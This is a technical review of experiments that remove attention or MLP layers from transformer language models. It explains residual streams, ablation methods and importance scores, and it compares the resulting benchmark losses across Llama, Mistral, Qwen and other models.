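# Dropping whole attention or MLP layers from language models, and what it shows about their roles across depth

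## What does it mean to drop a layer, and what could it show?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks with the same design, from a dozen in a small model to eighty or more in a large one. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer), which transforms the content at each token separately. In a layer-dropping experiment, researchers delete some of the attention or MLP layers from a trained model and measure how much worse it performs.

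Researchers drop layers partly to make models cheaper to run and partly to learn what the layers do. He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, removed half of the attention layers from Llama-2-70B, a model with 80 blocks, and reported a performance drop of only 2.4%, while removing MLP layers did far more harm. (The group published a revised version in 2026 as *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*.) Whether such a result shows a division of labour between the layers depends on what deleting a layer does inside a transformer.

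### The block and the residual stream

The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. One such vector then travels up through the blocks at every token position. If x is the vector that enters a block, the block performs two updates:

y = x + Attention(Norm(x))

z = y + MLP(Norm(y))

Norm (normalisation) rescales the vector to a standard size before the layer uses it. The result z enters the next block. The plus signs mean that each layer adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own, in which information persists until some layer deletes it. After the last block, one more normalisation and a matrix multiplication turn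 the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, which determine the probabilities.

Some model families, such as Pythia, run a block's attention and MLP layers in parallel, so both take x as input. The block's output is still the sum of x and the two layers' outputs.

An attention layer consists of several parallel heads. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with key vectors from that position and all earlier ones. It converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, uses them to average the positions' value vectors, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream. An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. It can use information from other positions only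 if an earlier attention layer has brought that information into the stream. A transformer without attention would therefore have to predict the next token from the current one alone. It could learn, in an example from Elhage and colleagues, that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

### Deleting one term of a sum

Because every layer adds, the stream at the top of the model is one long sum. With a for the output of an attention layer, m for the output of an MLP layer, and n blocks:

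final stream = embedding + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + aₙ + mₙ

Dropping the third attention layer removes the term a₃. The first update in that block changes from y = x + Attention(Norm(x)) to y = x, which leaves the stream unchanged. He et al. also remove the layer's normalisation, since only that layer uses it. The next layer still receives a vector of the right length, made mostly of the same terms as before, so the model runs without repair or retraining.

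This tolerance was first found in image classifiers. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted single modules from a trained classifier with 54 modules of the form y = x + f(x). Deleting most of them did not noticeably change the error, whereas a conventional 15-layer network, which does not add x back, fell to chance when it lost any one layer. They explained that a signal can go through each module or around it, so n modules give 2ⁿ paths from input to output, and one deletion leaves half of those paths intact. In *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019) applied the idea to transformers with LayerDrop, which skips layers at random during training so that users can later cut the model to a smaller depth. Transformers trained without it performed poorly after the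 same cut. In *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models*, Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020) found that ordinary training was enough for the language models BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Without the top six of its twelve layers, BERT lost an average of 2.91 points across a set of language-understanding tasks and XLNet lost 1.81, while removing bottom layers did the most damage. However, they fine-tuned each shortened model on its task after the cut, which let the remaining layers adjust and may explain much of the disagreement with Fan and colleagues' results on text generation. Both language-model studies mainly dropped what this report calls whole blocks. According to *Don't Drop Dropout*, training like LayerDrop has since largely disappeared from the recipes for large language models, so this kind of training does not explain why recent models tolerate deletion.

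### Direct and indirect effects

Deleting a layer takes one term out of the sum. It also changes the input of every later layer, so their terms change too. A toy model with three layers shows the difference between these two effects. The stream is a single number, there is no normalisation, and the input is 2.

| | Intact model | Layer 1 dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | 2 |
| Layer 1 adds half of its input | +1 | nothing |
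| Layer 2 adds its input minus 1 | +2 | +1 |
| Layer 3 adds a copy of its input | +5 | +3 |
| Output | 10 | 6 |

Layer 1 contributed 1 to the output, but removing it lowers the output by 4. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes this using terms from causal inference. The total effect is the whole change, here −4. The direct effect is the change from removing the layer's output while holding all other layers at their original values, which gives 2 + 2 + 5 = 9, a change of −1. The indirect effect is the change from keeping the layer's own output but giving the later layers the values they have after the deletion, which gives 2 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 7, a change of −3. The direct and indirect effects add up exactly to the total here because the output is a plain sum. In a real transformer, the final normalisation disturbs this addition somewhat, and McGrath and colleagues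 hold its scale fixed to compute direct effects.

Layer-dropping experiments measure total effects. In the 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues examined, early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect on the prediction. They mattered because of how later layers used their output. The model's structure also gives reason to expect large indirect effects from attention. The prediction comes from the stream at the last position, so whatever a layer adds at an earlier position can affect the prediction only if a later attention layer carries it to the last position.

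Indirect effects can also offset the direct effect. Suppose layer 3 adds whatever brings the total to 8. In the intact model, it receives 5 and adds 3. With layer 1 gone, it receives 3 and adds 5. The output is 8 both times, so the total effect of dropping layer 1 is zero, although its direct effect is still −1. A layer may therefore contribute to the output even when dropping it does no harm.

The effects of dropping single layers also don't simply add together. In the original toy model, dropping either layer 1 or layer 2 alone worsens the result by 4, but dropping both worsens it by 6 rather than 8. To learn the effect of dropping half of the attention layers, researchers therefore have to drop them together and measure the result.

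### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablation means disabling a component by replacing its output with another value. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of texts, and resample ablation uses its output on another text, drawn at random. Dropping a layer is zero ablation, because leaving a term out of a sum is the same as adding zero. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) describes its own deletions as zero ablation.

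The choice between zero and mean ablation affects how much is removed. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model, and there is no reason to expect it to stand for "no information". For example, a component might output 9 on one text, 10 on another and 11 on a third. Mean ablation replaces each output with 10, which removes only the differences between the texts. Zero ablation also removes the constant 10, which was present in every stream that the later layers received during training, so those layers now receive inputs unlike any they were trained on. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason zero ablation is harsher. In that work, pruned models had to keep more of their components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

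Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the current input. Spoofing is the harm caused by the replacement value itself, either because it resembles the output for a different input or because it clashes with the rest of the stream. To reduce spoofing, they use optimal ablation, which replaces the output with the constant that hurts the model least. Zero, mean and resample ablation also insert values that carry no information about the current input, and the best constant never does more damage on average than any of them. They tested the method on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, whether attention head or MLP layer, optimal ablation did 11.1% of the damage of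 zero ablation, 33.0% of that of mean ablation and 17.7% of that of resample ablation. By this measure, nearly nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation there was spoofing. These results come from one small model and one narrow task, with constants fitted to that task, so we can't assume the percentages hold for whole layers of a 70-billion-parameter model.

If a model still predicts well after a layer is dropped, it would predict at least as well with that layer's output replaced by the best constant. A harmless drop is therefore fairly strong evidence that the model, as it stands, can do without the layer's information on those inputs. A damaging drop is weaker evidence that the model needs this information, because the damage may come only from losing the constant. This uncertainty mainly affects the results for MLP layers, since those are the ones whose removal usually hurts predictions.

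### The importance score

A model with 80 attention layers offers far too many combinations to try, so experimenters need a way to choose. He and colleagues run sample texts through the intact model and compare the residual stream just before a layer's normalisation, X, with the stream just after the layer has added its output, Y:

importance score = 1 − cosine similarity(X, Y)

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A layer's score is one minus the cosine similarity between the residual stream before and after it, so a layer that barely changes the stream's direction scores near 0. He and colleagues compute all the scores once, then drop the lowest-scoring layers in a single step.

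Suppose the stream is (3, 4) and a layer adds (4, −3). The stream becomes (7, 1), the cosine similarity is about 0.71, and the score is about 0.29. If the stream is ten times as long, (30, 40), and the layer adds the same output, the cosine similarity rises to 0.995 and the score falls to 0.005. So a low score may mean that a layer adds little, or that the stream it adds to is already long. A layer whose output points in the same direction as the stream scores zero, even if it doubles the stream's length, as adding (3, 4) to (3, 4) does.

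The score also compares only a layer's input and output, without involving any prediction. It rests on the hypothesis that a layer which barely changes its input is redundant, but a later layer might respond strongly to that small change. In 2020, Sajjad and colleagues tried a similar criterion on whole blocks, using the special token that BERT-type models place at the start of a text to represent it. The criterion worked quite well on XLNet, where it selected upper blocks for removal, but not on BERT, where it selected some lower ones. The score is a useful rule of thumb for finding candidates, but judging whether a layer can be dropped requires benchmark results after the cut.

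### Routing, computation and the two-phase account

These experiments seem to bear on a common claim in interpretability research, the study of how models work inside, that attention and MLP layers have different roles. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes attention modules as primarily routing, aggregating and composing information across token positions, and MLPs as often transforming features and retrieving facts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly describes attention as carrying information across residual streams and MLPs as computing within one.

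The architecture guarantees that only attention can move information between positions, so no experiment is needed to show it. The architecture doesn't settle whether attention does much else, or whether most of the transforming happens in the MLPs, because a head's value and output matrices also transform the information it moves. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of heads that attend mainly to the current token and appear to erase information from its residual stream, rather than move information between positions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* also mentions that a head sees other positions only as they are at its own depth, so it may have to compute for itself something that those positions compute only in later layers.

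Good evidence supports the division in particular cases. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studies how a model reconstructs a word from two tokens. The researchers paired successful with failed reconstructions and copied one layer's output from one run into the other, which is called patching. Across 6,254 pairs that shared their first token, the attention output at the second token was nearly the same within each pair, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95. Patching that output closed 1% of the gap between success and failure, while patching the MLP output of the same block closed 53%. Attention had delivered the first token's information in both runs, and the outcome depended on how the MLP processed it together with the second token.

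The two-phase account extends this division of labour from a single block to the whole model. The early layers gather information from earlier tokens, and the later layers process it within each position. The title of *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) summarises this account. Lad and colleagues propose something similar in their hypothesis of four stages of inference, in which computation shifts from relying more on attention to relying more on MLPs around the middle of the model. In the models they examined, attention outputs were larger relative to MLP outputs in early layers than in later ones, and early heads put more of their attention on the five preceding tokens. They call the evidence tentative and the boundaries between stages fuzzy. The size of a layer's output is also a poor guide to what that output does.

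Dropping layers seems to be a more direct test. If attention has finished gathering information by the middle of the model, removing late attention layers should do little harm to performance, while removing late MLP layers should do more. The main result fits this prediction. However, this explanation requires the late attention layers to be idle, meaning that their output makes almost no difference to the prediction on the inputs tested, whatever the other layers do. There are at least three other reasons why removing a layer might do no harm.

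Dropping a layer may leave the answer unchanged because another layer does the same work. Suppose the model picks the right token whenever its logit leads by at least 1, and that lead comes from two layers that each add 2. The answer stays right if either layer is removed, but not if both are. A test that counts only right answers would miss the smaller lead after one removal. Removing layers in pairs or larger groups can reveal the duplication, because a layer that contributes nothing can be removed harmlessly whichever other layers are removed with it.

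Alternatively, another layer may take over by changing its output in response to the removal, as layer 3 did in the second toy model. McGrath and colleagues observed this kind of self-repair after removing single attention layers. A benchmark score cannot distinguish self-repair from duplication, so one has to record what the other layers add before and after the removal.

The layer may also be unnecessary only for the task being tested. A late attention layer may contribute little to answering a short multiple-choice question but be essential for copying a number from ten pages earlier. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy in Large Language Models* treats redundancy as a joint property of the model and the objective used to select layers for removal. In its experiments with three model families, two objectives and seven search algorithms, different objectives led to qualitatively different choices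 of which layers to remove. The paper suggests that there may be no universal ranking of layers. If so, a claim that a layer is redundant is incomplete unless it specifies what the model was doing when the layer was tested.

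## How many attention layers and how many MLP layers can a model lose?

Most language models that researchers have tested can lose about a third of their attention layers with a drop of two or three points on multiple-choice benchmarks, and the largest can lose about half. Removing the same number of MLP layers usually lowers scores far more, although removing only a few often has little effect. Several groups reported this pattern in 2024, using quite different methods to choose the layers. He and colleagues reported the most detailed figures, from dropping attention layers, MLP layers and whole blocks in the same models.

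### Dropping layers by importance score

He and colleagues computed the importance scores on 256 passages of web text, each 2,048 tokens long, and tested the shortened models without retraining.

The eight tasks used to test the Llama-2 and Mistral models are all multiple-choice. MMLU consists of exam questions from many subjects, while ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA cover school science. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, PIQA tests everyday physical knowledge, and WinoGrande asks what a pronoun refers to. BoolQ and RTE ask about the content of a short text. The evaluation software compares the probabilities of the possible answers instead of having the model write one, so damage to the model doesn't lower its score if the right answer is still the most probable. Four of the tasks offer four options and four offer two, so random guessing would average about 37.5%.

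The table gives average accuracy in percent over the eight tasks, from the 2024 preprint.

| Model | Layers or blocks dropped | Attention layers dropped | MLP layers dropped | Whole blocks dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (32 blocks, intact score 70.3) | 4 | 69.9 | 66.9 | 67.1 |
| | 8 | 69.8 | 53.4 | 58.6 |
| | 12 | 67.3 | – | – |
| Llama-2-13B (40 blocks, intact score 68.2) | 4 | 68.5 | 66.9 | 65.8 |
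| | 8 | 68.1 | 61.9 | 60.7 |
| | 16 | 66.1 | – | – |
| | 20 | 64.9 | – | – |
| Llama-2-70B (80 blocks, intact score 73.9) | 8 | 73.7 | 72.5 | 67.7 |
| | 16 | 73.8 | 65.9 | 54.4 |
| | 32 | 73.8 | 55.7 | 49.3 |
| | 40 | 71.5 | – | – |
| | 48 | 66.9 | – | – |

The difference between dropping attention layers and dropping MLP layers is clearest in the largest model, Llama-2-70B. It scored 73.8 without 32 of its 80 attention layers, almost the same as the intact model. Without 32 MLP layers it scored 55.7, halfway between the intact model's score and chance.

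Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, partly because the tables give no margins of error. Llama-2-13B's average score was slightly higher without four of its attention layers, but only because its RTE score rose by 2.9 points. Its average over the other seven tasks fell slightly.

Models can also lose some MLP layers with little damage. Dropping 8 of the 80 in Llama-2-70B lowered its average score by 1.4 points, and the damage became severe only between 8 and 16. Even then, it varied widely across tasks. Without 16 MLP layers, the model's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 83.8 to 53.6, close to guessing, while its accuracy on MMLU was 69.1, slightly above the intact model's 68.5. In Llama-2-13B, dropping 8 MLP layers gave the same MMLU score as dropping 8 attention layers, 54.5. Dropping MLP layers therefore does more damage than dropping attention layers on average across these tasks,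 but not on every task at every number of layers dropped.

Dropping 8 attention layers from Llama-2-70B lowered its score by 0.2 points and dropping 8 MLP layers lowered it by 1.4, but dropping 8 whole blocks lowered it by 6.2, more than the other two losses combined. The block scores may have led to a different choice of layers, which would explain part of the excess. The excess could also mean that the model can work without an attention layer partly because the MLP layer beside it is still there.

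### How large is the loss for Mistral-7B?

Mistral-7B's fall to 53.4 without 8 MLP layers is the sharpest contrast among the smaller models, but also the least certain. The model did better without 8 whole blocks (58.6), even though each of those blocks includes an MLP layer. Most likely, the scores used to choose MLP layers picked different ones from the scores used to choose blocks, and they were a bad set to remove. Much of the gap comes from one task, HellaSwag, where the model scored 33.6 without the MLP layers and 63.9 without the blocks.

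An appendix table in the same preprint shows a much smaller loss from removing MLP layers. Averaged over four of the eight tasks, Mistral-7B scores 61.9 after 8 MLP removals and 65.3 after 8 attention removals. In the main table, the averages for those four tasks are 46.0 and 66.9. Removing attention layers lowers scores less in both tables, but the gap is about 3 points in the appendix and about 21 in the main table. The preprint doesn't explain why the tables differ.

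*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) repeats the larger figure as one reason for studying only attention removal. It also cites a fall in Mistral's MMLU accuracy from over 60% to below 30% after four MLP layers are dropped, whereas He and colleagues' main table gives 61.7% after four and 53.3% after eight. The Llama-2 results are a safer basis for the general claim because they don't depend on a sharp drop in one score.

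### Where attention removal breaks down

Performance eventually declines as a model loses attention layers, and the decline can be steep once it starts. He and colleagues tested the two Llama-3 models on four tasks (HellaSwag, MMLU, OpenBookQA and WinoGrande), so the averages below aren't comparable with those in the table above. Random guessing would average about 31% on these four tasks.

| Attention layers dropped | Llama-3-8B (32 blocks) | Llama-3-70B (80 blocks) |
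|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.6 | 75.1 |
| 8 | 67.4 | 75.1 |
| 12 | 65.8 | – |
| 16 | 55.4 | 75.0 |
| 20 | 38.6 | – |
| 32 | – | 75.2 |
| 40 | – | 73.3 |
| 48 | – | 71.0 |

Llama-3-8B lost only 1.8 points over its first 12 removals, but another 10.4 over the next four and 16.8 over the four after that. MMLU fell the most, from 63.9 after 12 removals to 38.2 after 16 and 23.0 after 20, which is no better than guessing. Llama-3-70B still scored at its original level after 32 removals, then declined gradually.

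Size explains some of this difference, but the smaller models also differ among themselves. With half of its attention layers removed, Llama-2-13B lost 3.3 points over eight tasks, while Llama-3-8B lost 12.2 over four. On those same four tasks, Llama-2-13B lost 2.1 points. Llama-3-8B is smaller, newer and trained differently, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences.

The revised version of the study leads with Llama-3-70B rather than Llama-2-70B. He and colleagues report that removing half of its attention layers lowered performance by 1.8% and made it 43.4% faster, which matches the preprint's figures for 40 removals. Both the 1.8% and the 2.4% they reported for Llama-2-70B are differences in percentage points. Relative to the intact models' scores, Llama-3-70B lost 2.4% and Llama-2-70B lost 3.2%.

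Removing attention layers also saves more time than removing MLP layers, which helps explain why researchers have removed more of them. He and colleagues found that Mistral-7B ran 23% faster without 8 attention layers but only 6% faster without 8 MLP layers when given 2,048 tokens and generating another 2,048. Removing attention layers also saves memory, because each one stores keys and values for all earlier tokens while the model generates text. Dropping half of the attention layers in Llama-2-13B cut this memory from 52 to 26 gigabytes for a batch of 32 texts.

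### Dropping both kinds together

If some MLP layers can be removed with little harm, dropping a mixture of attention and MLP layers may be the best way to shorten a model. He et al. tried this with Joint Layer Drop, which puts the importance scores of all attention and MLP layers into a single list and drops the lowest-scoring layers.

Joint dropping first removed only attention layers, because those had the lowest importance scores. It started removing MLP layers after about 14 attention removals in Mistral-7B and about 18 in Llama-2-13B. Up to that point, joint dropping is identical to attention dropping. Beyond it, the remaining attention layers have higher scores than the least important MLP layers, so removing only attention would mean dropping layers the model probably needs while keeping less important ones.

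Dropping attention and MLP layers together outperformed dropping only one kind at high removal rates. Llama-2-13B kept 90% of its MMLU performance after losing 31 of its 80 attention and MLP layers. However, MMLU was among the tasks where this model tolerated MLP removal best, so this figure favours the method. He and colleagues also applied joint dropping to Vicuna-13B and compared the result with same-size models from Shortened LLaMA, a pruning method that retrains the model afterwards. The average scores were nearly equal, at 60.7 for joint dropping and 60.3 and 60.6 for the two retrained models. The jointly dropped model ran 1.45 times as fast as the original, against 1.23 and 1.22 times for the retrained models.

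The evidence that attention layers matter less than MLP layers comes from benchmark results after layers are dropped, and from experiments that choose layers in another way. The order in which joint dropping removes layers isn't separate evidence, because it follows directly from the importance scores, which only identify candidates for removal.

### Choosing layers by their effect on the output

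Two groups replaced the importance score with a greedy search based on the model's predictions. They try removing each remaining attention or MLP layer in turn, permanently drop the one whose removal does the least harm, and repeat the test on the shortened model.

Zhong, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *BlockPruner*, measured the harm by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. At a perplexity of 10, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. They used 256 samples of instructions and answers for the search and applied it to six models: Llama-2 and Baichuan2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Qwen1.5 with 7 and 14 billion. In the Llama-2 models, whose removals they examined in detail, the search removed only attention layers at first and began removing MLP layers later, as in joint dropping.

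They also restricted the search to one kind of layer at a time in the two Llama-2 models. Until 17% of the parameters were gone, removing only attention layers did less damage than removing only MLP layers and matched the unrestricted search. Beyond 17%, the attention-only models declined sharply, though the larger one declined later. An attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model has about 67 million parameters, according to *GatePrune* (2025), so 17% corresponds to roughly 17 of the 32 attention layers. Llama-3-8B broke down somewhat earlier, between 12 and 16 removals. An MLP layer in the 7-billion-parameter model has about twice as many parameters as an attention layer, so at any given percentage the attention-only model had lost about twice as many layers as the MLP-only model.

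The step-by-step search preserved much more of Qwen1.5-14B's performance than choosing all the layers at once. The intact model averaged 69.1 over five benchmarks. Zhong et al. found that this fell to 60.5 with the search, and to 40.8 when they measured the perplexity change for each layer once and removed the best candidates together. One likely reason is that a single round of testing may select two layers that do the same work. He et al. found no such benefit from repeating their own procedure. Without 8 attention layers, Mistral-7B averaged 62.1 on four tasks when they recomputed the importance scores after each removal, and 66.9 when they dropped all 8 in one step.

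Separating attention from MLP layers brought a smaller gain. For Qwen1.5-14B, the same search limited to whole blocks gave 60.1, compared with 60.5 when it could remove attention and MLP layers separately. For the other five models, the finer search improved the average by between 2% and 4%. The coarser search must have removed some MLP layers that the models could do without fairly well.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FINERCUT*, dropped whichever layer's removal least changed the whole probability distribution over next tokens. They compared this distribution with the intact model's using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and needed only ten passages of Wikipedia text. Perplexity, by contrast, measures how well the shortened model predicts the text itself.

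This search also tended to remove attention layers rather than MLP layers. Zhang and colleagues removed 34 of the 80 attention layers from Llama-3-70B and kept 99% of its performance, close to He and colleagues' result for 32 removals from the same model. In a second test, they used the search to remove a quarter of all layers, whether attention or MLP. Llama-3-70B's average over eight tasks fell only from 75.5 to 74.1, while Llama-3-8B's fell from 68.0 to 60.1.

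The search removed every attention layer from block 40 to block 70 of Llama-3-70B, and from block 18 to block 28 of Llama-3-8B. In the shortened 70-billion-parameter model, one attention layer is therefore followed by more than 20 MLP layers, which update each position's vector without adding anything new from other positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these MLP layers jointly process the last attention layer's output, which is close to the second half of the two-phase account. The experiment shows that the model still works without the removed layers, but the intact model may still have been using them.

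The location of these runs is weaker evidence than it seems. To save time, Zhang and colleagues let the search remove layers only from the last 60% of the model, unless they wanted to drop more than 40% of all layers. In the tests above, the search couldn't have chosen any layer in the first 40% of the model, even if removing it would have been harmless. The restriction doesn't affect the preference for attention over MLP layers, since it applied equally to both.

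Llama-3-8B allows a direct comparison between the search and the importance score, because both methods removed 16 of its 64 attention and MLP layers. When He and colleagues used the importance score to drop 16 attention layers, the model scored 38.2 on MMLU. When the search removed a mixture of 16 attention and MLP layers, the model scored 62.8, only 3.4 points below the intact model. The search did this well only when Zhang and colleagues measured changes in the output with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. When they used angle or distance instead, the MMLU scores were 41.2 and 46.7. The number of layers a model can lose before it breaks down therefore depends partly on the method, and a low score after 16 removals doesn't prove that the model needed 16 layers of that kind.

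### Dropping the last layers, or dropping at random

In *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024), Tyukin and colleagues removed the attention layers, the MLP layers or both from the last blocks of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, without scoring the layers by importance. The attention and MLP removals therefore affected the same blocks, so any difference between their effects can't be due to a score that chose attention layers well and MLP layers badly.

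| Last third removed | Llama-2-7B (intact score 54.3) | Llama-2-13B (intact score 58.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 52.5 | 56.8 |
| MLP layers | 43.4 | 48.2 |
| Whole blocks | 42.1 | 45.4 |

The scores are averages over ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models avoid common misconceptions. Removing MLP layers lowered the average about six times as much as removing attention layers in both models. (The tables in the paper show a drop of 10.3 points for MLP layers in the larger model. The text gives 13.1%, which matches the tables' figure for removing whole blocks.) Removing the attention layers as well as the MLP layers lowered the average by only another 1.3 points in the smaller model and 2.8 in the larger.

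As in He and colleagues' results, MMLU scores don't follow the average. Removing the last third of the attention layers lowered MMLU scores more than removing the last third of the MLP layers. Llama-2-7B scored 39.4 and 43.9 respectively, and Llama-2-13B scored 51.3 and 53.4. The averages are also slightly inflated for all the shortened models, because TruthfulQA scores rose as layers were removed.

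This design always removes the final block's layers. Tyukin and colleagues found that the final block changes the residual stream more than the other late blocks do, so part of the damage from removing MLP layers could come from the final MLP layer alone. When they repeated the experiment with the last block intact, removing attention layers still did little damage, with average scores of 52.4 and 56.8 after a third of them were removed. The MLP results from this repeat are hard to trust because, on three of the four benchmarks, the scores listed for removing MLP layers are identical in every row to those for removing whole blocks, which suggests a copying error.

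In *ElastiFormer*, Liu, Sui and colleagues (2024) removed components at random from Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. They measured how much worse it predicted mathematical and programming texts, and how often its top choice for the next token still matched the intact model's. Performance fell faster when they removed whole MLP layers than when they removed individual attention heads. This agrees in direction with the other studies, but a head is only one part of an attention layer, so the experiment provides little evidence about how many complete attention layers the model could have lost.

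In the main part of their work, Liu and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged and trained small routers to decide which parts of the model to use for each token. With routers trained on mathematical problems, Phi-3.5-mini needed only 12 of the 32 heads in each attention layer to match the original model's prediction loss on such problems. It could also skip the MLP layers for 20% of tokens without increasing this loss.

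Skipping the attention layers did hurt performance, even when the routers did so for only a few tokens. Liu and colleagues think this happens because each router receives one token's vector without its context, so it can't predict whether other tokens will need to attend to that one. Adding a very small number of trainable weights to the attention layers removed the drop in performance. A model may therefore have many spare heads in every attention layer and still depend on attention for nearly every token.

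### Newer models

Nearly all of these comparisons use open models released in 2023 and 2024. There seems to be no equally detailed comparison of attention and MLP removal for models from 2025 and 2026, whether dense or mixture-of-experts. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP layer with a set of smaller MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them.

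Recent papers tend to build on the earlier result and work only on attention. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* uses He and colleagues' method to remove up to 16 attention layers one at a time, and again finds that the layers scored as least important tend to be later ones. *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) removes the query and key weights from attention layers near the top of the model, so those layers no longer compute where to attend. *GatePrune* estimates the importance of attention layers from their weights alone. With 13 of 40 attention layers removed, it reached about the same perplexity as a method that runs sample text through the model.

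Studies of whole-block removal do include some newer models. *E³-Pruner* (2025) removed a quarter of the layers from Qwen3-32B, a model built for reasoning tasks, and reports an accuracy of 72.8%, but this figure doesn't show the separate effects of removing attention and MLP layers. In *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (2026), the blocks that two pruning methods selected for removal from Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were almost all between blocks 19 and 30 of 32. When the methods removed 39% of the blocks from Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all were between blocks 4 and 18 of 28. The late position of dispensable layers may therefore be specific to the Llama models and their close relatives, at least when attention and MLP layers are removed together.

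Further training for another purpose can reverse the usual result. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that E5-Mistral, a model further trained to find relevant documents, tolerated MLP removal much better than attention removal.

The direct evidence on mixture-of-experts models comes mainly from one older model, Mixtral-8x7B. When Zhang and colleagues removed a quarter of its layers, their search chose a more even mix of attention and expert layers than it had in the Llama models. Performance fell by 17.0%, compared with 11.6% for Llama-3-8B and 1.9% for Llama-3-70B. They conjecture that an expert layer can do more than an ordinary MLP layer, so the model doesn't learn to use several in a row to process the output of one attention layer. A single model can't establish this, and Mixtral also differs from the Llama models in other ways. It remains open whether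 the preference for removing attention carries over to mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the largest recent models.

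## How much does the answer depend on how layers are chosen and counted?

Removing attention layers does less harm than removing the same number of MLP layers under nearly every selection method that researchers have tried, but the size of the advantage varies widely. Removing a given number of blocks can leave a model's exam performance almost intact or reduce it to guessing, depending on which blocks are chosen. In the models discussed here, an MLP layer has two to five times as many parameters as an attention layer, and the advantage of removing attention shrinks or disappears when the same number of parameters is removed from each.

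### Why late layers score low

The importance score measures how far a layer turns the residual stream. Suppose the stream has length 10 and a layer adds an update of length 2 at right angles to it. The new stream has length √(10² + 2²), or about 10.2, so its cosine similarity to the old one is 10/10.2, and the score, which is one minus that, is about 0.019. If the stream has length 50 and the layer adds the same update, the score is about 0.0008. For a short update at right angles to the stream, the score is roughly half the squared ratio of the update's length to the stream's. Making the stream five times as long therefore lowers the score about 25-fold, even though the update is the same length.

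The residual stream tends to grow with depth because every layer adds to it. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) notes that in models that normalise before each layer, as nearly all current models do, updates shrink relative to the stream in deeper blocks. Ranking layers by importance score therefore tends to choose late layers for removal, even if they write as much to the stream as early ones.

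This tendency is partly justified, because each later layer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before using it. An update of length 2 is therefore a weaker signal in a stream of length 50 than in a shorter one. But the score doesn't measure how strongly the later layers respond to that signal.

Stream length also can't explain why attention layers usually score lower than MLP layers. The attention and MLP layers in the same block write into streams of nearly the same length, so the attention layer's update must be shorter or more closely aligned with the stream.

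### Choosing layers by their effect on predictions

*A deeper look at depth pruning of LLMs* (Siddiqui, Dong and colleagues, 2024) compared five scores on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. One, like the importance score, measures the angle between a layer's input and output. Two others divide the size of the update by the size of the input, each using a different measure of size. In the example above, the ratio of lengths is 0.2 for the shorter stream and 0.04 for the longer one, so these scores also fall with depth, but less steeply.

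The last two scores are Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide credit among members of a team. A layer's Shapley value is the average difference it makes when added to different subsets of the other layers. Siddiqui and colleagues measured this difference in two ways, by the model's prediction loss and by the distance between its logits and those of the full model.

Shapley values can detect duplicated work that removing one layer at a time misses. If either of two layers is enough to make the model choose the right token, removing just one changes nothing, so both score zero. The Shapley value gives each layer one half, because adding it corrects the answer when the other is absent and changes nothing when the other is present. However, many of the layer subsets used to compute Shapley values leave a badly damaged model, whose remaining layers receive inputs unlike any in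 training. A layer's value in such a model may be a poor guide to its value in one that has lost only a few layers.

For whole blocks, the angle and size scores mostly selected the second half of the model for removal, while the loss-based Shapley values selected blocks from the first half. Removing those earlier blocks kept the average prediction loss on web text lower, but MMLU accuracy fell drastically. When Siddiqui and colleagues computed the Shapley values from answers to the MMLU test questions and updated them as they removed blocks, the shortened models did much better on MMLU than those cut by angle. That result is an upper bound because the test questions were used to select the blocks, but it shows that the drop in MMLU accuracy came from using web text as the target.

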